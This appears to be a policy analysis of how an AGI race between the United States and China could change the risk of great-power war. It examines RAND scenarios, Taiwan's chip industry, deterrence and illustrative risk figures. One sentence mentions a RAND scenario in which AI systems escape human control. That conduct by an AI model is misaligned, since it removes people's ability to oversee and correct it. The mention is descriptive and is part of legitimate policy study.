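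Three of RAND's eight scenarios do not describe a lasting shift in power between states. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty that limits AGI, and the United States and China both cheat on it. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems escape human control and no state wins. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the only outcome RAND labels as war, China fears a permanent American lead and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. The war happens while the United States is moving toward that lead, before either side has AGI.

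The table below puts the same five questions to each scenario, then gives the likely effect on great-power war.

| | American lead | Chinese overtaking | Level race | Wide spread | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many great powers result? | One, or one far ahead | Two | Two | Three or more | No change |
| Does one state overtake another? | No, the gap widens | Yes | Often, by small margins | Many small cases | Only where it would have anyway |
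| Is the shift fast enough, given the cost of war, to rule out a deal? | Possibly, at the extreme | Probably not | Not unless a lead looks final | Probably not | No |
| Does nuclear retaliation still deter? | Probably, with most doubt here | Yes | Yes, but leaders may doubt it | Yes, between nuclear states | Yes |
| Would an attack help the state losing ground? | It might buy months | Very little | Yes, briefly | No | No |
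| Effect on great-power war | Up on the way, down afterwards | Up somewhat | Unclear | Unclear | Close to none |
| Strength of evidence | Weak | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Moderate |

### An American lead

In the two decades after the Soviet collapse, no state could contest American leadership and no great powers fought each other. If AI restored a lead of that size, great powers would probably avoid war with each other again, though the United States might often fight weak states. But that is the only unipolar period on record, and AGI might not bring it back. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The state that built it would have to find valuable tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth, weapons and influence, and some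 of those attempts could fail.

RAND's scenario for an American lead also depends on demanding conditions. The American government must take direct control of AGI, and rivals must end up more than a year behind in building it and years behind in using it. Chinese models are currently three to nine months behind.

The period in which one state gains a lead is more dangerous than the period after it. CNAS distinguishes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. The trailing state has the most reason to attack when its rival is close to AGI, because the threat seems near but the rival can't yet use AGI to defend itself. Once one state has AGI, it becomes the one tempted to attack, because it may want to stop the other from getting AGI too. CNAS adds that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. That could prevent a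 moment of panic, but it could also leave each government unsure which phase it was in.

Pavel and colleagues compare China in this position with Japan in 1941, which attacked a stronger country because of crippling American sanctions. They acknowledge that China, unlike Japan, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy. Another difference is that Japan's navy would have run out of oil in about two years, whereas a state cut off from foreign chips can keep using the ones it has and making its own. American chip controls slow China's progress without threatening to paralyse its armed forces, so they give China a weaker reason to fight than Japan had.

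In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could also let the United States reach AGI first, expecting China to be better at using it. They would then want to steal American research rather than destroy it. They might doubt, too, that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

An American lead therefore probably raises the risk of great-power war while the United States is pulling ahead and lowers it once the lead is secure. Japan's attack and, less clearly, Germany's choices in 1914 support the claim that the risk rises at first, but the Soviet Union's peaceful decline is evidence against it.

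### A Chinese overtaking

In RAND's scenario, China overtakes the United States by spreading AI through its economy faster, not through a single breakthrough. China replaces low-skilled workers with robots and sells surveillance systems abroad, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States, which puts up trade barriers and withdraws from the world. RAND assumes that AGI favours authoritarian governments, for instance by giving dictators the honest advice their subordinates are afraid to offer. It compares this assumption with Western fears during the Cold War that central planning would prove superior, which turned out to be wrong.

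This is the only scenario in which one great power clearly overtakes another. Houweling and Siccama linked such overtaking to a doubled risk of war, but the true increase is probably nearer to 50%. China has already overtaken the United States on some measures, and no war followed.

In this scenario, the declining state is a democracy with a strong army, and it would have to decide whether to fight before it lost its advantage. Attacking would gain it little, because air strikes can destroy a laboratory or a data centre but can't stop tens of thousands of factories from using AI. Power would also shift at roughly the pace of China's earlier rise, too slowly for any single year's change to rule out a deal.

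The American think tank CNAS nevertheless recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when it might act to keep China from building AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Planning for such action does not make it likely, and export controls already give the United States a milder way to slow China.

Declining great powers have often withdrawn from their commitments. If the United States withdrew from Asia, the risk of great-power war could fall even as the risk to its former partners rose. For example, if China conquered Taiwan and no other great power resisted, that would not be a great-power war.

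### A lead that keeps changing hands

In RAND's "Cold War 2" scenario, each country tries to deny the other research and chips, but both end up with roughly equal AGI. Today the two countries' models are close to equal, though their computing capacity is not. The obvious precedent is the Cold War, which did not lead to direct war between the superpowers. However, earlier rivalries between two dominant powers, before nuclear weapons, often ended in war.

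Frequent changes of lead in AI probably don't multiply the danger of overtaking, because having a better model for six months is not the same as having a larger economy or a stronger army. A state that expects to regain the lead also has little reason to fight over losing it. Suppose each state's share of the income from a disputed stake equals its chance of winning a war, and next year's income is worth 95 per cent of this year's. If a state's chance of winning falls by one percentage point for good, starting next year, its loss is worth 19 per cent of one year's income from the whole stake. If it regains the point after a year, the loss is about 1 per cent.

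This is no longer reassuring if leaders come to think that one of these leads will be final, for instance because AI has begun to improve itself very quickly. Any change of lead could then look like the final one. The state behind would also be tempted by sabotage, which would take little effort, since delaying its rival by six months could put it in front.

A level race is therefore more likely to bring constant sabotage and tense crises than a planned war. Such a race also encourages carelessness. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their published policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. If armed forces competed in the same way, they would put unreliable systems into service, and a malfunction in the Taiwan Strait could start a fight that neither government wanted. No data show how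 often such malfunctions lead to war between great powers, but if it has happened at all, it is very rare.

### Many winners, or slow ones

In RAND's "Wild Frontier" scenario, chips and models spread so widely that states, companies and criminals all have AGI. RAND likens this to American fears of nuclear proliferation in the 1960s. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine countries have them today. But a model is a file that anybody can copy, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories.

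Cheap AI alone would not turn middle-sized countries into great powers, which also need industry, money and armed forces. If it did help some of them become great powers, more pairs of great powers could fight (15 pairs among six powers, compared with three among three), and the wars that started might draw in more states. Bombing one country's data centres would achieve little, because the same models would be running in other countries.

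James Fearon thinks the main security danger from AGI is that it might let individuals and small groups make biological weapons. He considers it obvious that some of the world's 8 billion people would release a deadly pathogen if they could. This danger could give great powers a shared interest, as fear of proliferation once did for Washington and Moscow. It could also increase hostility between them if one blamed the other for someone else's attack. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be stronger.

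If AI instead raises output slowly everywhere, it should have little effect on the risk of war. Relative power would shift about as fast as it did between Germany and Britain before 1914, or more slowly, and nuclear forces would be as secure as they are now. The evidence is better than for the other scenarios, because researchers have studied ordinary economic growth more than any other power shift, and small yearly shifts have barely changed the risk of conflict. The remaining danger is that leaders might not believe the change was slow.

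### A decisive lead that does not exist

A government can misjudge an AI lead by thinking its own AI is far better than it is, or by fearing a rival's breakthrough that is not coming. The first mistake can lead to war at once, because a government that overrates its own strength may refuse every bargain its rival would accept.

If the rival also believed in the lead, it would give way and there would be no war, even though both were wrong. But if both believed the lead would arrive next year, the rival might attack now, before it fell behind. A false belief about present strength is therefore most dangerous when only one side holds it, but one about future strength is most dangerous when the rival shares it.

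The "missile gap" is a close historical parallel. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged this belief. The United States responded by building missiles faster, not by attacking. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States did attack Iraq in 2003 after mistaken claims about hidden weapons, but Iraq could not retaliate.

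Karl Mueller's account of deterrence explains the difference. An AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. A false belief about AI could supply the motive, but deterrence would fail only if leaders also believed that they could escape retaliation or that accepting domination would be worse than suffering it.

Frelinger and Mueller think it is dangerous in itself for states to expect that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AI companies have commercial reasons to encourage that expectation, and a government that wants to deter its rivals has reasons not to correct it. Washington and Beijing could therefore frighten each other with claims about the race that neither has tested.

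### Taiwan and the chips

Taiwan is the most likely place for any of these fears to lead to war, because China and the United States could fight over it even without AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war.

The island also makes most of the chips the AI race depends on. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) alone produces more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips (Klingler-Vidra, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, 2026). The American government wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reported in May that only one of the six plants TSMC planned in Arizona was running. The company has since raised its planned American investment to $265 billion (China Money Network,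 *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race*, 2026).

Many people in Taiwan regard this dependence as a "silicon shield" because it gives the United States more reason to defend the island, and therefore gives China more reason to leave it alone. The Stimson Center argues that cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield by tying American interests more closely to Taiwan's security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* suggests using the dependence to argue for stability, both at home and with Beijing.

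Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue the opposite in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. China once had its own reason to keep Taiwan's factories running, because it bought their best chips. American export controls have largely cut it off from those chips, so in a war China would now lose less of what it needs for AI, and the United States would lose more. *Superintelligence Strategy* goes further and warns that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage in AI.

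The opportunity would also be temporary. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. In 2025 even chips from the Arizona plant had to return to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a finished piece of silicon into a usable part. But every new American plant reduces what China could gain by cutting off the supply, so a Chinese government considering a cutoff would have a reason to act soon.

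The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the American lead would stop growing at once but take years to disappear. Suppose the United States has 72 units of AI computing capacity and China has 10, roughly the ratio of what each has added since 2022. If a war stopped all deliveries to America, while Chinese factories added 4 units in the first year and doubled their output every year after that, China would have 70 units after four years. Even this assumes that China's chip plants came through a war with the United States undamaged and could still get the foreign parts and machines they need.

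Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves think politics will decide what China does about Taiwan. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. But China's economy is weak, corruption scandals have cast doubt on its army, and Beijing may think American excitement about AGI is overblown, all of which weigh against an invasion. At most, chips give China another reason for a war it might want anyway, or affect its timing.

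China might blockade Taiwan rather than invade it. In November 2026, a commission that advises Congress on China warned that Beijing was developing the ability to blockade or quarantine the island, as 張 (2026) reported in *美國會報告揭中國正結合多重手段加大對台灣施壓「恐擾亂全球半導體供應」*. A blockade could stop chip exports without destroying the factories, and it would leave the United States to decide whether to fire first.

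Dependence on Taiwan's chips raises the stakes of a conflict over the island, which can make a crisis less likely but more dangerous. Fearon treats a nuclear crisis as an auction in which each side accepts more risk when it has more to lose by backing down. If each side valued the island at 30 and put its losses from a nuclear war at 1,000 on the same scale, each would accept about a 3 per cent risk of war. If chips doubled the island's value to both, each would accept almost 6 per cent. China would have more reason to avoid starting a crisis, since the United States would be less likely to back down. But if a crisis began anyway, the risk of war could rise about twice as high before either side gave up. The number of great-power wars over Taiwan would fall only if dependence on its chips prevented more than half of the crises.

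### What AI could do for peace

AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues list several ways. Faster growth might ease tensions and make scarcity a less common cause of conflict, and AI could help states monitor arms control agreements. AI might also be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort decisions, and it might help countries make commitments they could not break.

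Growth is the least convincing of these. Lebow found that states have fought over standing far more often than over material interest. AI could make goods abundant, but it couldn't make more than one country first or produce a second Taiwan, so states could still fight over rank and territory.

Better monitoring seems more promising. Software that searched satellite images for undeclared data centres would make a limit on computing capacity easier to check and trust, though it could not show what the computers were doing. But the same software could search for mobile missile launchers, and so might make states less confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

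Sarah Kreps makes the fullest case that AI could improve states' judgement. An AGI could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or trace the economic damage from sanctions back to the country that imposed them. Rival governments would build their own systems but agree on how to test them and present the results. If the systems gave similar forecasts, the governments would be less likely to misread each other. This requires each side to see roughly how advanced the other's AI is, and Kreps accepts that a state hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy.

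Such a system would help most with wars that start from misunderstanding, like the one in 1904, when Russia badly underestimated Japan. It would help less with preventive war, in which a declining state may understand its position well. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that a state that can process more information is more likely to spot "windows of opportunity and risk". A government that could see its window of opportunity closing might be more tempted to attack.

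AI could also give bad advice. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who thinks an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. The language models that played nuclear crises against each other were not a calming influence.

AI's most valuable contribution would be to make commitments binding, because fast power shifts are dangerous mainly when a rising state cannot bind itself to be moderate later. In principle, a state could put some of its weapons or money under an AI system that followed rules its rival had inspected. The rival would still need to know that the system it inspected was the one in use, and that nobody could switch it off. The same technique could make threats as hard to withdraw as promises, as Rendall and colleagues observe. A government that had tied itself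 to retaliation would lose the chance to back down, which is how most nuclear crises have ended.

So far, ordinary diplomacy has made more progress than any of these ideas. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### An illustration in numbers

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. They start from an assumed risk of great-power war of 0.5 per cent a year and show what happens if AI doubles or triples it. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the risk triples for five years and then drops to 0.1 per cent a year because one state is securely ahead.

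| Assumption | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year (baseline) | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 1.0% a year (doubled) | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| 1.5% a year (tripled) | 14.0% | 36.5% |
| 1.5% for five years, then 0.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The dangerous passage carries a higher risk of war than the baseline over ten years but a lower risk over thirty. The lower thirty-year risk doesn't justify racing to get ahead, because it depends on guesses that the passage is short and that the lead lasts. If the annual risk stayed at 1.5 per cent for ten years before it fell, the thirty-year risk would be 15.7 per cent, slightly higher than the baseline.

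The long peace between great powers is consistent with a yearly risk of war anywhere from almost zero to about 4 per cent, so history narrows the baseline only somewhat. In the table, varying the baseline across that range changes the risk more than AI does. A baseline of 2 per cent would give an 18 per cent risk over ten years with no effect from AI, while a baseline of 0.1 per cent would give only 3 per cent even if AI tripled it.

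The only usable estimate of the multiplier is between one and two, and it applies to one great power overtaking another. Nobody has a comparable figure for a fast shift in which neither power overtakes the other, for a false belief in a lead, or for the calming effect of an American advantage. How long the transition lasts depends on how AI develops, which can't be inferred from past wars. RAND did not estimate how likely each of its outcomes was, so there is no sound way to average the scenarios into one number.

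Published forecasts do not fill these gaps, and some are much more pessimistic than the baseline here. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that many analysts see a "double-digit probability" of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade. An invasion would become a great-power war only if the United States fought. If the chance of an invasion were 10 per cent and the chance of American intervention were 50 per cent, the chance of a great-power war over Taiwan alone would be 5 per cent over ten years, as high as the whole baseline.

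The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked more than 300 strategists at the end of 2024 whether they expected another world war within ten years, and about 40 per cent said yes. That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, which can be very different from the probability they would give it. If every respondent put the chance at 45 per cent, none should say yes, whereas all should if they put it at 55 per cent. Treating the 40 per cent as a probability would imply a risk of about 5 per cent a year, and at that rate the decades since Korea would have been very unlikely to pass without a great-power war.
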